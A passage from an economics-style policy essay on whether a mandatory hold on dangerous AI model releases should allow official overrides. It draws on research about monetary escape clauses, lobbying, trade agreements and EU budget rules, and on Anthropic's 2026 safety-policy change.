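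The threshold follows from Flood and Isard's loss function. Write g = πᵉ + k − u for the inflation that would bring output to the desired level. Society's loss is then (π − g)² + aπ², and the banker minimises (π − g)² + Aπ², where A = (1 + ε)a. Left alone, the banker chooses g/(1 + A), while the government would choose g/(1 + a). The government overrides if the banker's choice raises society's loss by more than c, which works out as

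|g| > [(1 + A)/(A − a)] √((1 + a)c).

With a = 1, A = 3 and c = 2, the threshold is 4. If g is 2, the banker chooses inflation of 0.5 where the government would choose 1, and the difference is too small to justify an override. If g is 8, the banker would prefer 2 and the government 4, so the government would override a choice of 2. The banker foresees this and chooses 3, which is just close enough to 4 to avoid an override. The government therefore never uses its power, even though the power changes what the banker does. Anyone judging a real escape clause by how often officials invoke it could easily miss this effect.

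For an AI hold, the counterpart would be a strict regulator and a minister who can override the hold but faces a personal or political penalty for doing so. Suppose the minister cares about the same losses as society and the penalty is equivalent to a loss of 50. The minister would lift the hold in the hospital emergency, where this prevents losses of 340, but not after a proven false alarm, where it prevents only 20. With this penalty, society keeps the gain of 17 from flexibility in emergencies but loses the gain of 8 from lifting ordinary false alarms. A penalty of 10 would allow both kinds of override, but also more overrides on weaker grounds.

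Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, report two real arrangements of this type. New Zealand's government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the UK Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". They doubt that the scheme works as well as the theory suggests, because a government can't precisely choose the banker's preferences and the cost of an override. People also have to believe that the government would intervene in a crisis and stay out otherwise. Since nobody can define "extreme" exactly, an opportunistic government may intervene when circumstances aren't extreme.

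Their alternative is a committee of two policymakers with overlapping terms who set inflation together, without an escape clause. Some policymakers always vote for zero inflation, and others would like to surprise the public, but the public can't tell them apart. A newcomer of the second type votes for zero after small shocks to build a reputation, but votes for surprise inflation after large ones. The committee therefore behaves roughly as if it had an escape clause. In their simulations, when a rigid rule and discretion did equally well, the committee did better than both, whatever the mix of types. An AI regulator could have a board like this, although members would have little reason to build a reputation if they rarely faced a trigger.

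People may also avoid making a commitment if overriding it would hurt them badly. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) gives this as a key reason why policymakers hold back from strong exchange-rate commitments. AI developers who write their own commitments would probably hold back too.

### When people expect the escape clause to be used

Obstfeld shows that even a well-chosen penalty for breaking a rule may fail. His example is a country in the European Monetary System, which held exchange rates fixed but let members devalue at some political penalty. Workers agree on wages before they know what shocks are coming. If they expect a devaluation, which would raise prices, they ask for higher wages. At the fixed exchange rate, those wages put people out of work, so the government has more reason to devalue.

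In Obstfeld's model the government devalues when

(α − γ)(x + k + u)² ≥ c,

where x is the devaluation that workers expect, u is the shock to employment (positive when it is bad) and k is the normal shortfall in employment. The weights α and γ measure how much a shortfall hurts with and without the fixed rate. A larger x means that a milder shock is enough to make the government devalue. Devaluations then become more frequent, which can justify the larger x. The same cost c may therefore be consistent with several sets of expectations, each of which comes true.

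One of his numerical examples has three such equilibria. He measures each loss by how much more variable the shocks would have to be to do as much damage under an ideal binding rule.

| Arrangement | Expected devaluation per period | Chance of devaluation | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rate fixed for good | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Escape clause, best equilibrium | 0.39% | 13% | 87% |
| Escape clause, middle equilibrium | 3.0% | 83% | 240% |
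| Escape clause, worst equilibrium | 4.4% | 99% | 329% |
| Full discretion | 4.5% | not applicable | 336% |

The escape clause does slightly better than the rigid rule if people expect the government to use it sparingly, and is more than twice as bad as the rigid rule if they don't. The clause's design doesn't determine which of these people will expect. The danger is smaller when the government has little temptation to devalue and is reluctant to accommodate what workers expect. Another of Obstfeld's examples with those features has only one equilibrium, in which the escape clause does better than both a fixed rate and discretion.

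A similar trap can arise with AI developers. In the earlier preparation example, preparing costs a developer 6, a hold costs it 12, and waiving the hold for an unprepared developer saves society 5. Suppose there are five developers, the trigger will fire for all of them, and the regulator incurs a fixed political cost of 12 to issue a waiver that covers everyone.

If only one developer is unprepared, a waiver saves society 5, which is less than 12, so the regulator enforces the hold. A developer that expects the others to prepare will therefore prepare too, and if all five do, society loses 5 × 6 = 30. If all five are unprepared, a waiver saves 25 and the regulator grants it. A developer that expects this has no reason to spend 6, since the regulator would still grant the waiver for the other four. Society then loses 5 × 15 = 75. Both outcomes are stable, but under an automatic rule only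 the first would be.

Raising the political cost above 25 removes the bad outcome, but also prevents an override in any emergency where the override would save less than that cost. The regulator could instead be required to decide on each developer separately and incur the political cost of 12 each time. No single waiver is then worth granting, however many developers are unprepared. This remedy depends on the savings from each waiver being independent of the others, which they might not be if customers could switch from a held model to one still on sale.

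### Capping discretion instead of pricing it

A fixed cost is only one way to limit an official. Amador, Werning and Angeletos, in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), ask which choices a rule should leave open when nobody else can check the official's reasons. In their model a person or government divides money between spending now and saving. The need to spend, θ, varies, and only the decider observes it. When the time comes, the decider maximises

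θU(c) + βW(s),

where c is spending, s is saving, and U and W are the benefits of each. The rule's author would prefer β to be 1, but the decider's β is lower, so the decider saves too little. This is like the minister in the previous section who gave later harm only half its proper weight.

They prove that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. They also find exactly when that minimum is all the rule needs, with the decider free to choose anything above it. If F is the probability distribution of θ and f its density, the condition is that

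F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

must never fall as θ rises, up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. Roughly, high needs must not become rare too abruptly. With β = 0.8, the density may fall by up to 6 percent for each 1 percent rise in θ.

The cap depends on how biased the decider is. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 0.8, the cap should bind in the half of cases where θ is above 1. With β = 0.5, it should bind in every case, so the best rule leaves no discretion.

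For an AI hold, this would mean letting the regulator shorten the 90 days as circumstances require, but never below a fixed minimum. The regulator would not have to prove anything to do this, which helps when the evidence is secret or hard to explain. The result does not help when the only choices are to hold a model or release it, because there is no middle option at which to set a cap.

The condition may fail if most holds are mildly inconvenient, a few are ruinous, and hardly any lie in between, because the density can then drop too steeply after the ordinary cases. In that case, the best rule may let the regulator shorten the hold by a few weeks or, in an emergency, lift most of it, but not choose anything in between.

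## How lobbying for overrides changes the choice

In the last section's example, a perfect override was worth 48 per trigger and the automatic rule was worth 40. But an official under pressure from a developer will probably sometimes override the rule when they shouldn't.

Let r be the share of real dangers in which the official wrongly lifts the hold, and g the share of false alarms in which the official correctly lifts it. Let L be the resources that everyone spends on lobbying, averaged over all triggers. Real dangers make up 60 percent of triggers, and each wrongful override loses 80, so wrongful overrides cost 48r per trigger. False alarms make up the other 40 percent, and lifting the hold in one saves 20, which gives a benefit of 8g. The override is therefore worth 40 − 48r + 8g − L, and it beats the automatic rule only if

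48r + L < 8g.

If lobbying costs nothing (L = 0), r must be below one in six when the official catches every false alarm (g = 1), and below one in twelve when the official catches only half of them.

The limit depends heavily on how often the panel is right.

| Danger is real when the trigger fires | Highest tolerable r if the official catches every false alarm | Highest tolerable r if the official catches half |
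|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 3% | 1% |
| 60% | 17% | 8% |
| 30% | 58% | 29% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% |

A little successful lobbying is enough to make the override worse than the rule when the panel is accurate, but it can take a lot when the panel is poor.

Emergencies also raise the limit on r. If one trigger in 20 is like the hospital case, in which lifting the hold saves 340, the override is worth having as long as r in the other cases is below about 54 percent. Allowing overrides only in emergencies would be better still, but developers would then have a strong reason to describe ordinary holds as emergencies.

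### What a developer would pay for a waiver

The inequality is of little use without a rough idea of r's size. *Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) provides one way to derive r. In its model of trade policy, interest groups offer contributions to a government in return for protection from imports, and politicians care about both the total they collect and the welfare of voters.

Suppose the official who can lift the AI hold gives equal weight to contributions and public welfare, and knows which alarms are false. A contribution could be campaign money or anything else the official values, such as a new data centre in a politically important district. A waiver lets the developer take business from its rivals, and the developer's gain is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. The rivals lose whatever the developer gains, so society as a whole is no richer, and releasing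 a dangerous model still costs society 80.

If nobody opposes the waiver, the developer can buy it whenever the developer's gain exceeds 80. This happens a fifth of the time, so r = 0.2. In a false alarm, the official lifts the hold without being paid, because doing so saves society 20, so g = 1. The loss from wrongful overrides is then 9.6 per trigger, which is more than the 8 that flexibility adds, so the automatic rule is better.

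Now suppose a campaign group would pay 10 to keep the hold in place. The developer must outbid the group and make up for the loss of 80, so it succeeds only when its gain exceeds 90. This cuts r to 0.1 and the cost of wrongful overrides to 4.8, so the override is the better choice unless lobbying wastes more than 3.2 per trigger. The group's 10 isn't enough to block a waiver in a false alarm, but a richer group could block some of these waivers.

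| Situation | r | g | Value of the override before lobbying costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No opponent | 0.2 | 1 | 38.4 |
| Opponent would pay 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 43.2 |
| Opponent would pay 30 | 0 | 0.9 | 47.2 |
| No opponent, and the official cannot tell which alarms are false | 0.6 | 0.6 | 16 |

The automatic rule is worth 40 throughout. The most worrying case is the last row, where the official knows only that 60 percent of triggers are real and so expects a waiver to leave society worse off by 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20 = 40. Any developer with more than 40 to gain can therefore get one by lobbying, whether or not its model is dangerous. Lobbying does far more damage when the official is poorly informed, even though the official cares just as much about the public.

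Public records of contributions may show little of this. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, describe a general version of the model in which each group first states what it would pay for each decision, and the government then chooses. No group pays more than it needs to. In the example, the campaign group pays only when the developer's gain is between 80 and 90, and then just enough to cancel the developer's advantage. It pays nothing in the other 90% of cases, but its offer raises the amount that a developer with a gain of 95 must pay for the waiver from 80 to 90.

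The result is also sensitive to the official's priorities. If the official gave welfare only 4 percent more weight than contributions, r would fall to one in six, the level at which the rule and the override are equally good. At 25 percent more, r would be zero.

Estimates from trade policy put the weight on welfare much higher than that. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in an empirical paper also called *Protection for Sale*, fitted the model to US trade protection in 1983 and found that the government gave welfare between 50 and 88 times the weight of contributions. At a weight of 50, a developer would have to offer more than 4,000 to get a dangerous model released, but could gain at most 100. If AI officials weighed welfare this heavily, the equal-weights calculation would be much too pessimistic, and the override would be much better than the automatic rule.

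These estimates are open to some doubt. *Free Riding and Protection for Sale* calls it puzzling that governments appear to care so little about contributions, given the many cases in which special interests have bought harmful policies cheaply. Contributions are also only one means of influence. Lobbyists can mislead officials they cannot buy, however much weight those officials put on welfare.

### What lobbying costs when the official is honest

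The L in the inequality excludes contributions because even a bribe only transfers money from one person to another, as Milgrom and Roberts point out in their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). The waste comes from the bad decisions the bribe buys and the time and effort people spend trying to influence the decision. For an AI hold, that would include engineers preparing a waiver application when they could be working on safeguards, and officials spending weeks reading it. Rivals and campaign groups would also have to prepare a response in case the application succeeded.

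These costs arise even if the official is clever and incorruptible. Milgrom and Roberts argue that a policy of ignoring all lobbying to make lobbyists give up is time-inconsistent, because the official will want to use any relevant information once it is available. The affected people often have that information, so refusing to hear them would lead to worse decisions. In the AI example, refusing to meet developers would reduce L but probably also g.

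A small amount of lobbying can make the override worse than the rule. With an honest official who catches every false alarm, r = 0 and g = 1, so the override is worse if lobbying wastes more than 8 per trigger. The developer gains 50 on average from a waiver, so the override would be no better than the rule if the developer and its opponents together spent 16 percent of that on the dispute. With the campaign group in the earlier example, about 6 percent would be enough.

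Milgrom and Roberts describe a business case in which a promise not to intervene seems to have failed. In the 1980s Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. But Houston had paid its key people large bonuses, and a Tenneco executive said the group had to apply the same standard of pay to everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34 percent of its management and 25 percent of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that mistaken judgment at head office and pressure from other divisions were both to blame. Similarly, a minister's promise to use an override only rarely might not discourage many applicants.

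Milgrom (1988) argues in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* that employees waste time trying to sway managers whose decisions affect them. An efficient organisation therefore limits managers' discretion, especially over decisions that greatly affect who gets what but otherwise matter little to the organisation. An ordinary false alarm comes fairly close to this description, because lifting the hold saves society 20 but may move as much as 100 from one company to another. The hospital emergency does not fit, because 340 is at stake for society. Milgrom's principle therefore supports an override confined to emergencies better than it supports a general override or none, provided someone can tell emergencies from ordinary false alarms.

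### Why a government might bind itself

In Grossman and Helpman's model, lobbies compensate the government for the damage done by the favours they receive, so it has no reason to limit its own discretion. This makes it unclear why a government that collects contributions would give up the power to sell waivers.

*The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1996; journal version 1998) explains why a government might choose to give up the power to protect industries. In the model, capital is stuck in one industry in the short run but can move in the long run. Investors who expect the government to protect an industry put too much capital into it. That capital is already in place when the lobby and the government bargain over protection, so the lobby's contributions don't compensate the government for that waste. The contributions may then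 be worth less to the government than the harm, in which case it would do better to commit to free trade in advance.

The AI equivalent of overinvestment is a developer that neglects safeguards because it expects a waiver. In the earlier preparation example, safeguards cost the developer 6, and society lost 15 if an unprepared developer obtained a waiver. A developer that expected to pay more than 6 for the waiver would build the safeguards instead, so the government can collect at most 6 from an unprepared developer, while society loses an extra 9. A government that weights contributions and welfare equally is therefore at least 3 worse off than under a binding rule, and would choose to bind itself. Only a government that valued contributions at more than one and a half times public welfare might prefer to keep the power to grant waivers.

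*A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 2005), a later paper by the same economists, makes the case less one-sided. It compares agreements that fix exact tariffs with agreements that set only a ceiling. An exact tariff ends the lobbying once the governments have signed. Under a ceiling, a government can still choose a lower tariff, so the protected industry has to keep paying to prevent this. Governments in the model prefer the ceiling because these payments make the industry less profitable and so discourage overinvestment. Similarly, an unprepared developer would prepare if a waiver reliably cost it more than 6. But a regulator who would rather waive the hold than enforce it would struggle to charge for the waiver.

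Companies might also want the power to override removed. Dixit and colleagues show that when lobbies compete only for transfers from one another, they can end up in a prisoner's dilemma in which the government captures all the gains. The lobbies would all be better off if they could agree beforehand not to lobby. AI developers who expected to spend years buying waivers and opposing their rivals' waivers might prefer a rule that nobody can lift.

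Governments may have bound themselves for this reason. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare cite a study arguing that the main benefit of the North American Free Trade Agreement for Mexico was to strengthen its commitment to open trade and investment.

### When only the official knows how strong the pressure is

Trade agreements usually contain escape clauses, which let a government raise tariffs above the agreed ceiling in exceptional times. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (2005) model such a clause as two ceilings, a low one for normal times and a high one for exceptional times. In their model, only the government itself knows how much political pressure it is under, so any government that wants a tariff above the low ceiling will claim that times are exceptional. The low ceiling then never restrains anyone, and the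 agreement is no better than one with a single ceiling.

Suppose an AI law required a minister to keep the hold for at least 90 days in normal circumstances and at least 30 in exceptional ones, and let the minister judge which applied. A minister who wanted a shorter hold would always call the circumstances exceptional, so the real minimum would be 30 days. The comparison is imperfect because the governments in Bagwell and Staiger's model regard strong political pressure as a good reason for an exception, and legislators writing a safety rule presumably would not. But the result would be the same if the permitted reason were secret intelligence or the minister's own assessment of the economy.

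Bagwell and Staiger show that the clause can become useful again if using it has a drawback for the government. The government might have to pay its trading partners, wait before using the clause again, or apply exactly the high tariff even if it would prefer a slightly lower one. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government that protects an industry under the escape clause for some number of years must then wait the same number of years before doing so again. Beshkar (2010) finds that the threat of limited retaliation by trading partners is also enough to deter opportunistic use.

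Bagwell and Staiger take political pressure as given. In Buzard's *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* (2020), lobbies create some of it. If strong pressure opens the escape clause, an industry that wants the higher tariff will lobby until the pressure is strong enough, and the normal ceiling will never apply. The government is telling the truth when it invokes the clause, since the pressure is real. Making it compensate its trading partners does not help much, because the industry gets the whole benefit of the tariff while other people bear nearly all of the cost. Buzard suggests that this is why the World Trade Organization ties its escape clause to measurable economic indicators, which a lobby can't simply produce.

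An AI escape clause should therefore not depend on anything a developer can bring about. "Serious public concern" would be a bad ground for lifting a hold, because a developer could pay for a campaign to create it. Disruption to customers is only a little better if the developer can promise hospitals the new model for the week the hold would begin.

Buzard also weakens the argument that reputation can replace a rule. Patience helps a government keep its word, but a patient lobby is also willing to spend more to get the agreement broken, because it would then benefit from higher tariffs permanently. In some cases even a very patient government can't sustain the best agreement.

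### Pressure to hold a model when the trigger has not fired

Campaigners may want an official to impose the hold on a model whose forecast was below 30 percent. The official can err here too. Suppose that 10 percent of the models below the threshold are in fact dangerous. Let k be the share of these that the official correctly holds, and h the share of the harmless models that the official wrongly holds. Each dangerous model caught is worth 80, and each harmless model held costs 20. The power to impose a hold is therefore worth having if

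18h + L < 8k,

with L now the cost of lobbying per model below the threshold.

If the official catches every dangerous model and lobbying is free, the power to impose a hold is worth having even if campaigners get the official to hold up to four in nine harmless models. The power to lift a hold stops being worthwhile once developers get the official to release one dangerous model in six. On these numbers, the official can give in to campaigners more often than to developers before the power stops being worthwhile, because releasing a dangerous model does four times as much harm as delaying a harmless one. The difference would shrink or reverse if the harm from delay were much greater than 20, as in the hospital emergency.

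The power to impose holds also creates many more occasions for lobbying, because campaigners could contest every new model, whereas the power to lift holds matters only when the trigger fires. If 20 models fell below the threshold for every one above it, and lobbying cost 1 per model, lobbying over the models below the threshold would cost 20 for each time the trigger fired.

In Grossman and Helpman's framework, campaigners acting alone would often lose. Suppose the forecast is 10 percent, so that a hold would on average avert harm of 10 at a cost of 20. The campaigners would have to offset the net loss of 10 and also outbid the developer, which might have as much as 100 to lose. But the developer's rivals gain whatever it loses. If they support the campaign, their money cancels the developer's, and the campaigners need only a little more than 10 to win. An official who hears safety arguments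 from a competitor should remember that the competitor gains from a hold, although the arguments may still be correct.

### Which side is better organised

A developer that seeks a waiver only for itself gets the whole benefit, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to share the cost of lobbying. The public gains a great deal from avoiding a disaster, but each person's share is small and most people will leave the lobbying to others. This is the free-rider problem that the economist Mancur Olson described, and *Free Riding and Protection for Sale* applies it to firms that benefit from a tariff whether or not they helped pay to lobby for it. Industries can overcome the problem when enough is at stake. Buzard attributes a delay of more than four years in the US-South Korea trade agreement mainly to the US car industry's concerns.

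A developer's rivals are in an intermediate position. If they all lobbied together, they would offer the same amount to stop the waiver as the developer would offer to get it. These sums would cancel, and the official would weigh only the real loss of 80 or the real saving of 20. The override would then work perfectly apart from the cost of lobbying.

The rivals may not all lobby against the waiver, but one might be enough. Suppose ten rivals would share the loss equally and only one lobbies. It offers a tenth of what the developer stands to gain, so the developer wins only if its gain is above about 89, and r falls from 0.2 to 0.11. With five rivals, a single opponent offers a fifth, and a developer whose gain is at most 100 can never buy the release of a dangerous model. It therefore helps that there are few leading AI developers. Bombardini finds that industries with more unequal firm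 sizes receive more trade protection, which fits the idea that large firms will lobby on their own. But this evidence is about tariffs, and a rival that expects to need its own waiver next year may prefer not to oppose this one.

If the trigger binds every leading developer at once, rivals have no reason to oppose a general waiver, and campaign groups may be its only opponents. But a general waiver does not let one developer take business from another, so developers together would pay less for it than the sum of what each would pay for a waiver covering only itself.

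An official who decides on waivers one at a time, as triggers fire, will also tend to face developers when they are most motivated to lobby. Before a trigger fires, no developer knows for certain which model it will affect, and the cost of a hold is hypothetical. Afterwards, one company has a finished model and can calculate what each day of delay costs. Campaign groups probably have the most influence just after an accident, when the public is paying attention, and the least in quiet periods, when few people would notice a waiver.

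### Whether lobbyists bring useful information

The best reply is that developers know more about their models than anyone else, so an official who listens to them may catch false alarms that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the official would spot half of the false alarms alone and all of them with the developer's help, that help raises g from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 4 per trigger. The help is worth having only if it raises r by less than about 8 percentage points (one twelfth), and this limit is lower once the cost of lobbying is counted.

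Advice from an interested party can be useful if the official knows which way the adviser is biased and can check what the adviser reports. A sensible official will then treat missing evidence as bad news. If a developer could easily have run a standard safety test but doesn't show the result, the model probably failed. Milgrom and Roberts say that officials can sometimes correct for distortions in what people report by accounting for their incentives, but not when the incentives are unclear or the subject is too complex. Their example is the US Congress, which depends on the armed forces for information about military spending. Congress can't tell genuine concern for national security apart from personal ambition and rivalry between the services. Even if it could, it wouldn't know what information the armed forces had withheld.

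Selective reporting can make accurate test results misleading. The last section's follow-up test cleared half of the harmless models and 5 percent of the dangerous ones. A harmless model was therefore ten times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, above the ratio of six needed to justify lifting the hold. Now suppose the developer commissions five such tests, with independent errors, and shows the official only one passing result. A harmless model will pass at least one of the five 97 percent of the time, and a dangerous model 23 percent of the time. The ratio falls to 4.3, and the chance that the model is dangerous is still 26 percent. The official should keep the hold, but an official who believed there had been only one test would estimate that chance at 13 percent and lift the hold.

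An opponent can correct this by revealing the failed tests, but only if it can find out about them. A campaign group without access to the model can do little more than point out that there may have been other tests. Two opposed experts who both depend on the developer's account of its model are not much better than one. An outside evaluator that can run its own tests is a much better check, and the official learns something even when the evaluator has no objection.

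Some claims carry almost no information, whoever makes them. A developer will say that a 90-day delay would let a foreign competitor take the lead, whether or not this is true, and a campaign group will call the risk unacceptable whether it is 10 percent or 60 percent. If the official can't check a claim, and the speaker would be just as likely to make it if it were false, it should not change the official's estimate.

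## How pressure moves to the trigger when overrides are closed

Under an automatic rule, nobody can grant a waiver, but a developer still gains just as much from releasing its model. It will therefore probably shift some of its effort from seeking a waiver to keeping the trigger from firing. It might dispute the test, argue for a narrower definition of the dangerous ability, or press for a change to the rule's text. Changing one forecast may be enough. In the running example, the five panellists' mean was 33 percent. Persuading the most worried panellist to lower their forecast from 62 to 45 percent would cut the mean to 29.6 percent, and there would be no hold.

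### Dividing effort between two routes

A developer with two ways to escape a hold will spend on each until a little more effort brings the same return on both. Let w be the chance that it can get a waiver, and f the chance that it can bend the forecast, meaning push it below the threshold. Either is enough, so the developer escapes with probability

w + f − wf.

Say that escaping the hold is worth 50 to the developer. It pays for both efforts in advance, and they cost 100w² and 100f², so each extra percentage point is dearer than the last. The developer does best when

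50(1 − f) = 200w and 50(1 − w) = 200f.

In each equation, the left side is the value of a slightly higher chance of success and the right side is its cost. Solving them gives a 20 percent chance on each route. The developer spends 4 on each route and escapes 36 percent of the time.

If the legislature abolishes the override, w is zero and the second equation gives f = 25 percent. The developer now spends 6.25 on the forecast. When a waiver was possible, a distorted forecast helped the developer only in the 80 percent of cases where the waiver would have failed. Now it helps in every case. The developer escapes the commitment less often, but the forecast is wrong more often.

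The effect is larger for harmless models. A developer with a harmless model has no reason to distort the forecast if the official recognises false alarms and lifts the resulting holds without being lobbied, but under an automatic rule it has as much reason as any other developer.

A campaign that succeeds in lowering the forecast can also do harm that a waiver doesn't, because it leads customers, other regulators and the people guarding the model to believe the model is safer than it is. After a waiver, they still know that the panel said 33 percent.

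### What European governments did under a deficit limit

Budget rules provide better evidence than AI does so far, because economists can compare what governments reported with what happened. Milesi-Ferretti (2000), in *Good, Bad or Ugly?*, modelled a government whose fiscal rule applies to measured figures, which can differ from the true ones. The chance of detecting creative accounting depends on how much of it there is and how transparent the budget is. In the model, governments use it more when keeping the rule does more harm, as in a recession, and less when getting caught would hurt them more.

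The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact limits annual deficits to 3 percent of GDP. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, tested Milesi-Ferretti's idea on 15 EU countries between 1980 and 2003. In principle, a government's debt should rise each year by the amount of its deficit, and any difference is called a stock-flow adjustment. Some adjustments are innocent, such as borrowing to build up a pension fund. But a government can cover a state company's losses and record the payment as a purchase of shares, which raises its debt but not its deficit.

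From 1980 to 1997, these adjustments had almost no correlation with deficits (−0.03). From 1998, when the pact became binding, to 2003, the correlation was −0.53, so large adjustments tended to go with small reported deficits. In a regression that allowed for differences between countries, each extra percentage point of adjustment went with a deficit about 0.25 points lower. The reduction was about 0.6 points for governments whose debt was set to grow by more than 3 percent of GDP, and there was no clear effect for the others. The trade-off was strongest, close to one for one, for the part of the deficit that comes from the business cycle, which is especially hard to cut.

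Errors in measuring deficits could also produce a negative correlation, because the adjustment is what remains after subtracting the deficit. But they would presumably have done so before 1998 too.

Governments can also win arguments about definitions. In 1995 the German government took over 204 billion marks of debt from the Treuhandanstalt, the holding company for former East German industry. Germany's statistical office wanted to count this towards the deficit, but the finance minister, Theo Waigel, objected, and the EU's statistics agency agreed with him. Germany's debt rose that year by more than 6 percent of GDP beyond its deficit, and the government didn't need an exemption.

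Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026), in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*, raise doubts about other research on these adjustments. They show that subtracting the wrong version of the deficit leaves part of it in the adjustment and creates a spurious correlation. Correcting this for 27 EU countries between 1995 and 2024 shrinks the correlation between the adjustment and the budget balance from −0.77 to −0.13. This doesn't directly refute von Hagen and Wolff, who subtracted the overall deficit, as Alves and colleagues recommend, and found a correlation in the opposite direction. But it does suggest that hidden deficits are too uncommon to show up in an average across all countries and years. Alves and colleagues also cite Alt and others (2014), who found that the pact encouraged accounting gimmicks mainly in countries with opaque budgets.

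Optimistic forecasts were another way to comply on paper. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, compared official budget forecasts with outcomes in 17 European countries. The forecasts were too optimistic by an average of 0.5 percent of GDP one year ahead and 2.4 percent three years ahead. Before the financial crisis, eurozone governments forecast a deficit above the 3 percent limit two years ahead only once. Yet eurozone countries exceeded the limit more often than the other European countries.

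Using the euro made no clear difference to forecast bias by itself. But when eurozone countries were already over the deficit limit, their one-year forecasts were more over-optimistic than those of non-euro countries with similarly excessive deficits, by about 1.7 percent of GDP. This estimate is no longer statistically significant when Frankel and Schreger also let the effect of the deficit's size differ between the two groups, because being over the limit overlaps so much with the size of the deficit. Taken together, the two measures still show that eurozone countries with large deficits made the most over-optimistic forecasts.

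Among eurozone countries over the limit, the one-year bias was smaller by 2.7 percent of GDP where an independent body published its own budget forecasts. No EU government was legally bound to use those forecasts, so they may have helped by making optimistic official forecasts harder to defend. But Frankel and Schreger caution that countries that value honest forecasts may be more likely to set up such bodies.

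These studies support only part of the argument about overrides. They suggest that a limit pushes governments to manipulate figures they control, especially when compliance is expensive. They don't compare a rule that allows overrides with one that forbids them, and eurozone governments could also break the limit openly. It is an inference that governments would have reported their figures more honestly if they had had an easier way to escape the limit.

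### Declaring a threshold at Anthropic

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy implied that the company would pause if a model reached certain thresholds before the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached them. One argument for dropping the pause was that it had become so costly that it put pressure on this judgement.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The next thresholds seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought a model might well cross them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without a pause or something close to one. So declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could be "extremely damaging to the company", with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure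 to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, list this incentive among the justifications for the change. Anthropic's announcement (2026) does not mention it, but describes a related temptation to define the later safeguards in a way that made compliance easy. Anthropic says it chose not to because this would have undermined the policy's intent.

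The evidence makes Karnofsky's account plausible. According to Anthropic, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this isn't enough to show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial was also ambiguous. Honest assessors could defend saying that the risk is high or that it isn't, so pressure could change the decision without anyone lying.

Anthropic was among the developers that applied stronger safeguards in 2025 without having established that a model had crossed the threshold. This doesn't count against Karnofsky, because those safeguards were manageable for the company. Anthropic was cautious when declaring a threshold crossed was a fairly small burden, and Karnofsky reports pressure when declaring one would have been ruinous, as the theory predicts. However, this is only one company, and nobody has shown that the pressure changed a decision.

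Karnofsky is also an interested party. He has financial ties to Anthropic, worked there, and had pushed for the change for about a year. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raised the conflict of interest, and one objected that a commitment the company can change at any time is not a commitment. His admission is somewhat more credible because it is embarrassing, but it also helped justify what Anthropic wanted to do.

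Karnofsky's argument is compatible with keeping the pause. If the prospect of a pause distorts a company's judgement, an outside evaluator could make the judgement instead. That would address the distortion, but not his separate objection that a pause by one company would do little good. Williams and Freund note that the new policy still relies largely on Anthropic's own reporting.

### When an open override is better than a hidden one

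The two-route example shows how much the choice depends on the trigger. As before, the danger is real in 60 percent of cases, the harm is 100, and a hold costs 20, but the cases now include every model that an honest forecast would have caught. The official lifts the hold in every false alarm, while developers with dangerous models divide their effort between the waiver and the forecast. The table gives the value to society per case, before the cost of lobbying.

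| Cost of bending the forecast | Automatic rule | Rule with an override |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody can bend it | 40 | 36 |
| As in the example | 30 | 30.7 |
| Half as much | 20 | 23.5 |

The automatic rule is clearly better when nobody can distort the forecast. It loses half its value when the forecast is easy to distort, because developers keep half of all models from triggering a hold. The rule therefore suits a trigger that depends on an outside panel with a fixed question and good access to the model much better than it suits a threshold that the developer declares for itself.

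The override does better in the last two rows only because the official spares harmless models. If the official couldn't recognise false alarms and developers with harmless models lobbied as hard as the rest, the automatic rule would do better in all three rows.

Allowing overrides is not enough to protect the forecast from pressure, because developers can try to influence the forecast and also lobby for an override, as they do in the example. There, the override reduces the chance of a distorted forecast for a dangerous model only from 25 to 20 percent, and it gives the developer a second way to escape the commitment.

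A penalty for deception can change this. In von Hagen and Wolff's model, a government that wants to borrow more than the limit allows can breach it openly, hide the borrowing, or do both. Open breaches and hidden borrowing each have a fixed cost plus a cost proportional to the square of the amount. Giving up desired borrowing also has a cost proportional to the square of the amount given up. For example, a government might want to borrow 6 percent of GDP when the limit is 3 percent, with a fixed cost of 1 for an open breach and 3 for hiding. If every squared amount has a weight of 1, the government's best version of each choice is as follows.

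| Choice | Borrowed openly above the limit | Hidden | Given up | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comply | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Hide only | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Breach openly only | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Do both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

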